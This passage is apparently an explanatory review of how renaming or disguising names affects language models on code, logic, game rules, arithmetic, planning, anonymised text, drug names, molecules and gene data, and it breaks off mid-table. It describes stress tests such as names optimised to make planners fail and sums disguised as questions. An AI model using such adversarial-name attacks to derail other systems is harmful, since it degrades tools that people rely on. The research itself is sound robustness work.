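These losses are moderate, and all three models kept more than four-fifths of their original scores. The agents also took more actions when Chen and colleagues changed the names, reworded the problem, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it all at once. More than 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the project, not editing or testing. On one problem from Django, a widely used web framework, an agent took 37 actions in the original version and 217 in the altered one but arrived at the same repair.

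Knowledge of these particular projects could explain much of the difference. Before the agents saw any files, Chen and colleagues gave the models small parts of each problem description. Each model produced details that were not in the prompt, such as which file needed changing, on more than 65% of the problems, and recalled part of the actual repair or its tests on more than 18%. The new names make such memories harder to use because the agent no longer knows where to look.

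If so, renaming should lower scores less on problems that a model can't have seen. Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 problems created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the changes, whereas the same changes had lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.8% to 35.6%. This supports their explanation, but a proportional drop on the new problems would have been only four or five problems, which chance could hide.

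The strongest agents can also work in languages that have almost no names. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents standard programming exercises in four deliberately strange languages. One, Brainfuck, has eight single-character commands and stores values in numbered cells instead of named variables. On average across the four languages, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. The languages are public and the models may have learned something about them in training, so this isn't a renaming test.

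The best agents succeeded by putting names back. They wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, using named variables to keep track of the memory cells. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 out of 80 to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. Written advice to use the method hardly helped the weaker agents, but ready-made Python tools for it increased the number of problems solved from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini and from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

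## Why can a misleading name do more harm than a meaningless one?

The best coding agents coped with strange languages by putting useful names back, but losing a useful name is only one way that renaming can hurt. A misleading name removes the help the original gave, as a meaningless name does, and also brings associations that may point to a wrong answer. If a model does worse with misleading names than with meaningless ones, the difference roughly measures the harm from those associations.

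The results so far are mixed. QwQ-32B handled unfamiliar symbols in short programs fairly well but failed almost completely when the meanings of familiar symbols were swapped. In Blocksworld, o1-preview did better with misleading names than with random strings, although the prompts also differed. Logic is worth a closer look because psychologists had studied how familiar content interferes with logical reasoning for decades before language models existed.

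### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers". It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are actually true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example of each combination of validity and believability.

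| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The whale argument is valid, like the earlier one about flying whales, and its conclusion is false only because its first premise is false. The rose argument has a true conclusion, but its premises don't establish it, since many things that need water aren't flowers.

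The two valid arguments have the same structure, so a tester can turn one into the other by changing the names. The names support the right answer in the robin version and conflict with it in the whale version.

In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024, first posted in 2022) tested people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, on newly written syllogisms. Both people and models were more accurate when believability and validity agreed. As in the 1983 experiment, their main mistake was accepting believable conclusions regardless of the logic. Most of them were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion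 was unbelievable.

People and models leaned slightly towards calling arguments with nonsense words valid, though GPT-3.5 and an older model, Chinchilla, leaned strongly that way. Nonsense words are therefore not a neutral baseline. A model with this bias will do well on the valid arguments and badly on the invalid ones, so whether misleading names look worse than meaningless ones can depend on what share of the test arguments are valid.

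Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason card task. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break the rule. Many people choose D and 3, but the rule allows any letter behind a 3. Far more people answer correctly when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The correct cards are then beer and 16.

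The models also did better with realistic rules, and the difference was statistically significant for three of the five. The large models generally beat the people, who were not significantly better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15% of participants, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only with realistic rules. Writing out its reasoning let one strong model reach fairly high accuracy on the arbitrary and nonsense rules too.

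The card task is better evidence that familiar content helps than that misleading content harms. D and 3 don't conflict with anyone's beliefs, but they lack the help that beer and a drinking age provide. The syllogisms test harm better because a believable conclusion can make a wrong answer look right.

### Belief bias in newer models

Newer models show the same effect when they answer immediately, but much less of it when they write out their reasoning. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested models on 1,280 syllogisms about categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models on a held-out portion of the syllogisms.

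| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, answer only | Qwen2.5-32B, written working | Qwen3-14B, answer only | Qwen3-14B, written working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect as the average of how much believability helps on valid arguments and how much unbelievability helps on invalid ones. For Qwen2.5-32B without working, these gaps are 39.1 and 30.5 points, so the effect is about 35. With working, it falls to about 10. For Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, the effect falls from 21 points to less than two.

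*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often showed the same belief bias when they reasoned step by step as when they answered directly. Their reasoning looked logical but could justify a plausible conclusion that didn't follow from the premises. The models had at most 512 tokens for each answer, much less than a reasoning model normally uses, so they may have had too little room to correct a first impression.

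Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agreed and when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 points, ranging from under two points for the best models to 46.9 for the weakest. These figures may not measure belief bias alone, because the researchers labelled every nonsense conclusion "unbelievable". By their own counts, 38 of the 78 "conflicting" arguments must have been valid ones about things like "blargs" and "zimons", which contradict nobody's beliefs. A model that tended to reject arguments containing strange words would therefore look biased.

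In early 2026, SemEval, a yearly set of competitions for language-processing systems, included a contest in judging syllogisms by their logic alone. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry built around Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small reasoning model. The model scored 84% when it judged the arguments by itself, with a content effect of about 15 points. When it only translated the sentences into logical notation and a theorem prover judged the arguments, the system scored 96%, with a content effect of about two points.

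Notation alone doesn't remove the problem. In a third version, the model translated the arguments into formulas and then judged the formulas itself, and its content effect was 20 points. The formulas still contained predicates named after the things in the argument, such as "computer", so the familiar associations remained available.

Most systems in the contest had no measurable bias. Kartáč and colleagues worked out how large an effect an unbiased system would appear to show by luck. If its accuracy is a, and each of the four groups contains N arguments, the expected figure in percentage points is about

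200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

With 98% accuracy and about 48 arguments per group, this comes to 2.3 points. Only four entries in the main English contest showed an effect too large for chance to explain. But these results are weak evidence about language models, since many systems gave part of the work to a conventional program. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, got a perfect combined score by extracting each argument's form and looking it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a much smaller content effect after rewriting arguments in abstract form, so removing names can help when they interfere with reasoning.

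More recent models can still fail to drop a conclusion when they should. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a judgement after new information weakens it. On problems about what is normally true, GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer from yes to no only 3.5% of the time. The bias was much smaller on problems about inherited properties, and extended reasoning suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. A prior judgement outweighs the information in the prompt here, as it does in the separate failure of accepting a conclusion because it is believable.

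### Game rules with three kinds of names

Following the rules of a game takes many steps, unlike a syllogism, which takes one, and the names matter at each step. In General Game Playing, a field of AI research, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and has to work from those alone. Apart from a few keywords, whoever writes the rules can choose any names. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) used 35 such games, including chess, checkers and a version of Pac-Man, in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*.

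The models received the rules and a sequence of five moves, and had to list every fact that was true afterwards. A simulator supplied the correct list. The renamed versions replaced the names with random strings of five to eight characters, numbered placeholders such as "term1", or ordinary nouns such as "chair" and "forest". The table shows how often each model's list was exactly right.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Dictionary words |
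|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

All four models scored lowest when dictionary words replaced the original names. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell nine points when the names were changed to random strings, and another 12 when the random strings were changed to dictionary words. If random strings carry no associations, misleading meanings caused more than half of the total drop, and losing the original meanings caused the rest.

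Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild. That fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept 88% of its score with random strings, but not the weaker models. GPT-OSS 120B kept only about a fifth of its score with random strings and 4% with dictionary words. The researchers suggest that the placeholders did more harm than random strings because "term17" and "term71" are easy to confuse. Measured by exact positions, though, placeholders did more harm only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama. The other two models did very slightly better with placeholders than with random strings.

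The effect of renaming also depends on how answers are scored. An exact match counts a position as wrong if a single fact is wrong, and a large game can have many facts. The study also measured overlap, which is the number of facts that the model's list and the correct list share, divided by the number that appear in either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average overlap was 0.865 with the original names, 0.898 with random strings, 0.852 with dictionary words and 0.822 with placeholders. On this measure, random strings did no harm, and placeholders did more harm than dictionary words. So Gemini 2.5 Pro usually got most of a renamed position right, with a few mistakes. Some of its failures were only formatting errors, such as the wrong brackets.

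The gap grew with the length of the sequence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, placeholders lowered the share of exact positions by 8.9 points after one move and 18.1 points after ten. The researchers suggest that models find it harder and harder to keep track of symbols without familiar names. But errors also accumulate over a sequence, which could produce the same pattern even if no move gets harder. A model that gets each move right 98% of the time will get ten in a row right 82% of the time, while one that gets each move right 96% of the time will do so only 66% of the time.

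The most direct sign of old knowledge overriding a rule came from *farmers*, a game tested with its original names. Its rules left out two things that common sense would include, so a player who bought or grew one kind of goods lost any other kind they held. When asked whether the rules contained mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission. But when the models simulated the game, they behaved as if the missing rules were there.

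### Sums disguised as sentences

Names that are harmless alone can also mislead in combination. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits and operators in simple sums with words and told the model what each word stood for. In one prompt, "34825 + 6071 =" became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". Each word or comma stood for the symbol in the same position, so "what" meant 3, "France" meant plus and the comma meant 6. The correct response is 40896, although the prompt reads like a question whose answer is Paris.

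The researchers used five sums at each level of disguise and ran each one ten times. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| What the symbols spell out | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| A statement | 82% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| A request for a longer answer | 60% | 60% | 94% | 100% |
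| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 40% | 88% | 94% |

Unrelated words hardly affected accuracy. The large losses came when the words formed a disguised request, the kind of text developers train chat models to respond to. Even so, the models seldom answered the request. At the hardest level, DeepSeek-R1 answered it 10% of the time, o1 answered it 6% of the time, and the other two models never did. GPT-4o attempted the sum every time but still got 60% of the answers wrong.

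GPT-4o might have taken "answer in one word" as a real instruction and skipped its working, making arithmetic mistakes more likely. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that such phrases could affect the results. But requests for short answers can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o's score also fell to 60% when the disguised request called for a longer answer, such as a step-by-step account of Pythagoras' theorem.

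The sample is small, because ten repetitions of a prompt provide much less information than ten different prompts. One awkward sentence out of five can change a score by 20 points. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also have identical scores at four of the five levels, which would be a surprising coincidence and is a reason not to rely on their exact figures.

The researchers' own results for o1 don't support their conclusion that language models have no genuine capacity to reason. The model made no mistakes at the first four levels and got 94% right at the fifth, which would be very hard to do by relying on what the sentences mean. The experiment also doesn't show that reasoning training makes models more vulnerable, because OpenAI's reasoning model did better than the other OpenAI model tested, while DeepSeek's did worse.

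### Names chosen to make plans fail

The names in these experiments came from people or from chance, so a deliberate search might find more harmful ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026) ran such a search in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, using three planning tasks: Blocksworld, walking to an object on a grid, and fetching a key to unlock a door. They compared random English words, names a small model produced when asked for deceptive ones, and names optimised to make plans fail. A solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. The table shows how often two reasoning models produced a working plan in a single attempt.

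| Task and model | Original names | Random words | Deceptive names, not optimised | Optimised names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |
| Go to an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| Go to an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 77% | 60% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |

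On the door task, DeepSeek-R1's retention was 88% with random words as names and 17% with optimised names. The optimised names also hurt o4-mini's performance, although the search for them had used neither model to measure success. The two models must therefore share some weakness.

The 14% figure reflects an extreme case rather than the effect of an ordinary misleading name. Names that another model merely rated as deceptive were not reliably worse than random words. o4-mini did considerably better with those names than with random words in Blocksworld and on the door task. In Blocksworld, random words hurt o4-mini's performance almost as much as optimised names did.

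DeepSeek-R1 did much better with optimised names when it chose one action at a time and saw the result before choosing the next. Its success rate rose from 29% to 92% on the task of reaching the object, and from 14% to 53% on the door task. But when it translated each problem into code and left the search to a formal solver, its success on the door task fell from 98% with the original names to 3% with optimised ones. A solver can only help if the model writes the rules correctly, and the optimised names seem to have disrupted that step. By contrast, meaningless labels had done little harm in the earlier experiment on planning programs.

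Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each optimised name meant from the description of the task. It recovered most of the original meanings, about as well for the names that had ruined its plans as for those that hadn't. When the researchers rewrote the problems using its own translations, it solved most of them. The results for o4-mini and Blocksworld were similar, though with somewhat more translation errors.

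DeepSeek-R1 therefore had enough information to understand the task but often failed to use it while planning. Similarly, in *farmers*, Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the missing rules but played as if they were present. Adding a translation step may undo much of the damage, because it separates working out what the names mean from deciding what to do.

The written working partly shows what went wrong. On the task of reaching an object, DeepSeek-R1 used expressions of self-correction, such as "wait", about 61 times per problem with the original names. With optimised names, it used them about 34 times where its plans mostly worked and only four times where they mostly failed. A model that stops checking itself will miss mistakes it could have caught. But in Blocksworld the count was about the same for the original names (45) and the optimised names that caused failures (43), so a drop in self-correction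 can't explain the failures in general.

### Do associations compete with the rules?

A natural explanation for all this is that a familiar name calls up what the model learned about it in training, which then competes with the rule in the prompt. The best evidence comes from inside the models. At each stage of its computation, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged these lists over the arguments that a model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted one average from the other:

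v = mean(valid) − mean(invalid)

The result is a direction that stands for "valid" in that model. The same method, applied to plain statements instead of arguments, gave a direction for "true". If the two concepts were separate, the cosine similarity between their directions should have been near 0. In the two models from the table, it was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 would mean identical directions. For two unrelated concepts used as controls, it was between −0.17 and 0.13.

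The researchers then changed the numbers while the model was working. Adding the "true" direction could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the "valid" direction could make it call a false statement true. Unlike a comparison of test scores, this gives causal evidence that the two judgements share some computation.

The overlap between the two directions doesn't explain everything. They were about as similar when models wrote out their working, even though the content effect then almost disappeared. Writing out the working must somehow keep the overlap from deciding the answer. When the researchers pushed Qwen2.5-32B away from judgements of plausibility, its content effect fell from 35 points to seven, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. Most of the errors had moved to other arguments. Competition from beliefs therefore seems to explain which arguments that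 model got wrong better than it explains how many it got wrong.

Training data could produce the overlap in more than one way. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so a model has little reason to learn the difference between validity and truth. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy the mistakes of the people who wrote the text. Nobody has yet tested these ideas by changing a model's training data.

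Awkward tokens don't explain well why misleading names do harm. Random strings usually take more tokens than English words, yet all four models followed the game rules better with random strings than with dictionary words. Confusion between similar names can't explain that result either, since "chair" and "forest" are easy to tell apart, though it could explain some of the harm from numbered placeholders.

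The dictionary words are also hard to explain by competition, because the researchers chose them to be neutral, and "chair" doesn't suggest any particular wrong move. The problem may instead be ambiguity, since in a long piece of working "chair" could be a symbol or part of an ordinary sentence, whereas a random string can only be a symbol. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

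Competition from ordinary meanings fits best as an explanation when those meanings lead to a specific wrong answer, as when + is redefined to mean subtract or an invalid argument ends in a familiar truth. When the new names are merely irrelevant, as in many of the planning and coding tests, misleading names have sometimes done less harm than meaningless ones. Competition could also explain why partly scrambled theorem names did more damage than fully scrambled ones, and why AI agents followed their data more closely once researchers hid the gene names.

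## What is lost when the name itself carries knowledge?

Most of the tests so far used closed tasks. But many questions in medicine, chemistry and biology depend on knowledge that the name brings to mind, so renaming would lower even an ideal solver's score. The size of the drop depends on what else the problem contains, since a document, a table of measurements or solved examples may supply some of the same knowledge.

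### Ordinary and medical text

Organisations that handle private documents often remove the names before giving the documents to a language model. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects performance. A program replaced each name with a category and a number, so "London" became LOC-1 wherever it appeared in a text and "Berlin" became LOC-2. The program then put the original names back into the model's answer before the researchers scored it. They tested five models on 6,210 questions from 11 benchmarks. The table shows the scores of three of the models on six of the benchmarks, before and after the renaming.

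| Benchmark | Content | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Questions about retrieved documents | 80% → 32% | 69% → 34% | 82% → 38% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 63% → 55% | 47% → 42% | 71% → 61% |
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 88% → 83% | 91% → 88% | 87% → 83% |
| ARC | School science | 62% → 64% | 84% → 79% | 95% → 91% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about long texts | 70% → 70% | 63% → 62% | 75% → 73% |
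| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 61% → 60% | 70% → 78% | 69% → 74% |

Most of the losses were small, but all five models lost between 22 and 48 points on RGB, where a model has to find answers in documents that also contain irrelevant material. This is odd, because the documents should still contain the answer under its new name. Deußer and colleagues conclude that the task depends on exact names, but faulty editing could also be responsible. Their program finds about 91% of the names in a text, and an RGB question with its documents contains 35 different names on average, compared with fewer than nine for MuSR. If the program changes a name in the question but misses it in a document, no solver can connect the two.

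The five models lost three to seven points on MedQA, but that doesn't show that names matter little in medicine, because the program replaces only two or three names in a question and leaves most of the symptoms and test results that a doctor would reason from. The scoring is also doubtful. In a question about an infertile man with a history of lung infections, the program replaced three of the four possible answers with labels. The model guessed the one answer it could still read, which was wrong, and received full marks. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 91%, higher than the far larger Qwen2.5-72B, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

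Only some of the edited questions remained solvable. One ARC question asks when a solar eclipse occurs. After the Earth and the Sun were renamed, the correct answer read that the Moon blocks LOC-1 from LOC-2, and the model missed it. A solver who knows what a solar eclipse is could still have chosen that answer, because the Moon comes between the Earth and the Sun regardless of which label stands for which. Another question gives the price of a euro as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and asks what happened to the euro. The program replaced both prices with labels, so they could no longer be compared. The model wrote that a euro now cost more dollars, which it could not have known from the edited question, and then concluded that the euro had lost value.

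TruthfulQA was the one benchmark where renaming mostly helped. Four of the five models gained between one and eight points, and GPT-4o mini lost one. Deußer and colleagues suggest that familiar names trigger false associations and labels don't, which would make this effect similar to the content effects in logic. They did not test the idea, and in the TruthfulQA example they print, renaming made the answer worse. A model correctly named the United Kingdom as the European country with the most Nobel laureates in science, but answered with a blank placeholder when "Europe" became LOC-4.

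Accuracy depended heavily on how the names were hidden. In a separate comparison on MuSR, GPT-4o mini scored 73% with the original names and 70% with numbered labels. It scored 58% when a label gave only the category, such as "city", and 52% when one identical mark replaced every name. Numbered labels rename people but keep them distinct, whereas category labels and identical marks are abstractions that merge them, just as "a man" merged Ben and Carl in the height puzzle. Much of the damage blamed on anonymisation may therefore come from deleting the text's structure. Telling the model that its input was anonymised made no clear difference.

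Averaged over the 11 benchmarks, retention was 90% for Qwen2.5-72B and 92% for Teuken-7B, the weakest model, which is hardly a difference. The researchers also conclude that more capable models depend more on names, because Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average and Teuken-7B lost 2.3, but Teuken-7B scored much lower to begin with. All five models date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so the results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

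### The endings of drug names

The World Health Organization sets standard endings for many classes of drug, so a drug's name often indicates its class. A name that ends in "-cillin", for example, normally belongs to an antibiotic related to penicillin. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to invented beginnings to make names such as "dimicillin". Models were more likely to accept these names as real drugs of the class indicated by the ending than to accept wholly invented names such as "dimiglimto", and some models even accepted "tablecillin".

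Invented names also let researchers estimate how much of a model's knowledge of a real drug comes from the ending of its name. Suppose a model picks the right description with probability 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin, an invented name with the same ending, and 0.1 for dimiglimto, an invented name without it. The ending alone accounts for (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of what the full name contributes. Mo and colleagues applied this kind of measure to 653 real drugs. When Qwen2.5-7B chose between descriptions, it relied mainly on the ending for 206 drugs and on the whole name for 157, and it showed no reliable knowledge of another 250. When it answered questions about treating particular conditions, it relied mainly on the ending for 110 drugs and on the whole name for 187.

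Qwen2.5-7B's explanations rarely mentioned the ending of a drug's name, even when its answer depended on it. In 70 such cases with real drug names, the model chose the right description 51 times and mentioned the ending three times. Relying on endings can also cause mix-ups between drugs with similar names. OLMo-3-7B, another small open model, described antazoline as working the way naphazoline does. A replacement drug name is therefore meaningless only if its ending is also new.

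### Molecules under six levels of disguise

Chemists can also identify a molecule by its structure, written as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Ethanol is CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen, and other marks show branches, rings and double bonds. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) found that reasoning models can read this notation. At its highest setting, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly counted the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms for 89% of molecules in standard SMILES. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 11%.

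The same molecule can be spelled in several ways, such as CCO or OCC for ethanol, and o3-mini did substantially worse when the spelling was chosen at random. A familiar spelling seems to help a model much as a familiar name does, although random spellings may also be harder because they can put neighbouring atoms further apart in the text.

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, used SMILES to measure how much a model depends on knowing what it is predicting. They tested nine models, three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on three properties:

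- solubility in water
- lipophilicity, which is how strongly a molecule prefers an oily liquid to water
- atomisation energy, which is the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into single atoms

The prompt contained 0, 60 or 1,000 molecules with their values for a property, and the model had to predict that property for other molecules. The researchers hid information in three ways. They replaced the property's name with "molecular property" or "sample property". They multiplied the values by −1 and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100, so that remembered values would no longer match. They also swapped each symbol in the SMILES strings for another, which preserves the structure but makes the molecules hard to recognise.

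The table shows the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions and the true values when the prompt contained 1,000 examples. A correlation of 1 means the predictions and true values fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Level | Property | Values | SMILES symbols | Solubility | Lipophilicity | Atomisation energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
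| 1 | Named | Original | Original | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Named | Rescaled | Original | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 3 | "Molecular property" | Original | Original | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 4 | "Molecular property" | Rescaled | Original | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 5 | "Sample property" | Original | Swapped | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 6 | "Sample property" | Rescaled | Swapped | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

When everything was hidden (level 6), the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35 for lipophilicity but only from 0.96 to 0.92 for solubility. There were only 150 test molecules, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but the fall for lipophilicity is too large for that. The 95% confidence interval for the lipophilicity correlation runs from 0.62 to 0.81 at level 1 and from 0.22 to 0.48 at level 6, and eight of the nine models did worse at level 6.

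Memorised answers don't seem to explain the fall. When Busch and colleagues asked for lipophilicity values without giving examples, the models got the first three digits right only 0.33% of the time. The rate was 0.13% for antiviral measurements published in 2025, after the models' training data ended, and 96% for atomic weights, which appear widely online. More likely, Gemini 2.5 Pro could no longer use its general knowledge of which structures make a molecule lipophilic. It may also have lost some ordinary names. The researchers write that the models received only SMILES strings, but their sample level 1 prompt also lists names such as benzene and toluene.

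When everything was hidden, no language model clearly beat a very simple method that needs no knowledge of chemistry. Busch and colleagues counted how often each character appears in a molecule's SMILES string, then fitted a weighted sum of the counts to the 1,000 examples. Swapping the symbols makes little difference to such counts. The method gave a correlation of 0.89 for solubility, 0.40 for lipophilicity and 0.90 for atomisation energy.

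The researchers treat a score that survives the disguise as a sign of robust reasoning. That is generous for solubility, because a model could score nearly as well by counting the characters that are common in the written forms of insoluble molecules. Knowledge made the clearest difference for lipophilicity, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than character counts at level 1 but no better at level 6.

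The models did learn from the examples, though. In another test on solubility, Busch and colleagues passed the values through a wave-shaped function, so molecules with very different solubilities could receive the same number. Knowing a molecule's real solubility was then almost no help. With the name and the symbols hidden too, Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.49 for a standard method that averages the values of the most similar known molecules.

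Hiding only the property's name had little effect. The test used 45 boiling points from Wikipedia, many of which the models had memorised. Given 30 of them as examples, the nine models together got 61% of the others right to three digits when the prompt named the property, and 51% when the prompt called it only a "molecular property". A model that recognises the example values as boiling points can recall the rest without the name.

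When the researchers also rescaled the values, exact matches fell to 2%, but some models could partly undo the rescaling. When Gemini 2.5 Flash got the first digit right, it also got the second right 56% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Recall dropped to roughly chance level only after the researchers disguised the molecules too.

Prior knowledge may sometimes have interfered with learning from the examples. In 19 of 27 combinations of model and property, 60 examples gave a lower correlation than no examples. Busch and colleagues suggest that a few examples conflict with a model's prior knowledge without being enough to correct it. But the prompts also differed. The model only had to give a number when it had no examples, but with 60 it had to find similar molecules and average their values, which could worsen its predictions if its own estimate was already better.

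In the most striking case, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation for atomisation energy rose from 0.06 with everything shown to 0.44 with everything hidden. Misleading knowledge may explain less of this gain than the awkwardness of the original energies, which are large negative numbers. GPT-5 also did much better once the energies were rescaled, and Flash had already made nearly all of its gain at level 4, where the molecules were still readable.

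### Genes and diseases

Text-only models lost far more when the names belonged to genes. *GenoMorph* (Halder, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the disease linked to a genetic variant. In the renamed version, an arbitrary symbol replaced the name of each gene or other molecule, so BRCA1 might become "gene_1" throughout. Some systems also received the DNA sequence around the variant, which was the same in both versions.

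| Model | Input | Original names | New symbols | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Text | 70.3% | 8.6% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | Text | 61.4% | 12.8% | 21% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Text | 89.0% | 49.3% | 55% |
| BioReason | Text and DNA | 90.7% | 60.3% | 67% |
| GenoMorph, final version | Text and DNA | 97.6% | 94.8% | 97% |

Gemini and GPT-4o had no training on the benchmark, so "gene_1" gave them no useful information, and their scores fell sharply. The small Qwen3 model lost 39.66 points but still answered about half of the questions correctly. Halder and colleagues list it among the trained models, which may explain the difference. Each gene kept the same symbol in the training and test questions, so a model could learn "gene_1" as a new name and associate it with a certain disease, just as it might have learned to associate BRCA1 with breast cancer.

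The same possibility makes GenoMorph's 97% hard to interpret. Halder and colleagues see it as evidence that their system reasons about biological pathways instead of recalling which gene goes with which disease. But the system could also have learned the new symbols or re-identified the gene from its DNA. Access to DNA was not enough by itself, since BioReason had it too and lost 30 points. An early version of GenoMorph scored only 56% with the new symbols, and a change in training raised that to 90%. The study is good evidence that a specially trained system can do without the usual gene names, but it doesn't establish how.

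### When a name crowds out the evidence

A gene's name can also keep a model from using the data it is given. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave AI agents files of measurements from individual cells and multiple-choice questions about them. One question asks which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker. The researchers then deleted PECAM1 from one copy of the file. In another copy, they swapped its measurements with those of PAX7, another of the four options, so that the data pointed to PAX7.

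Six agents made 16 runs on this question, and all 16 chose PECAM1 from the original data. All 16 chose it again after the researchers deleted it from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing and picked it anyway as "the only option left". When the data pointed to PAX7, 11 of the 16 runs still answered PECAM1.

The pattern also held over a wider set of 18 questions, where the three Claude models averaged 95% with the original data and 83% with no data. The data therefore added only 12 percentage points to what the models could get from memory and the wording of the questions. When the evidence was reversed, the models followed it 61% of the time.

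An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it analyses data badly or because it gives its memory more weight than the data. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with an arbitrary code, such as G21386, in both the files and the questions. The table shows the average results for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.

| Measure | Gene names shown | Gene names hidden |
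|---|---|---|
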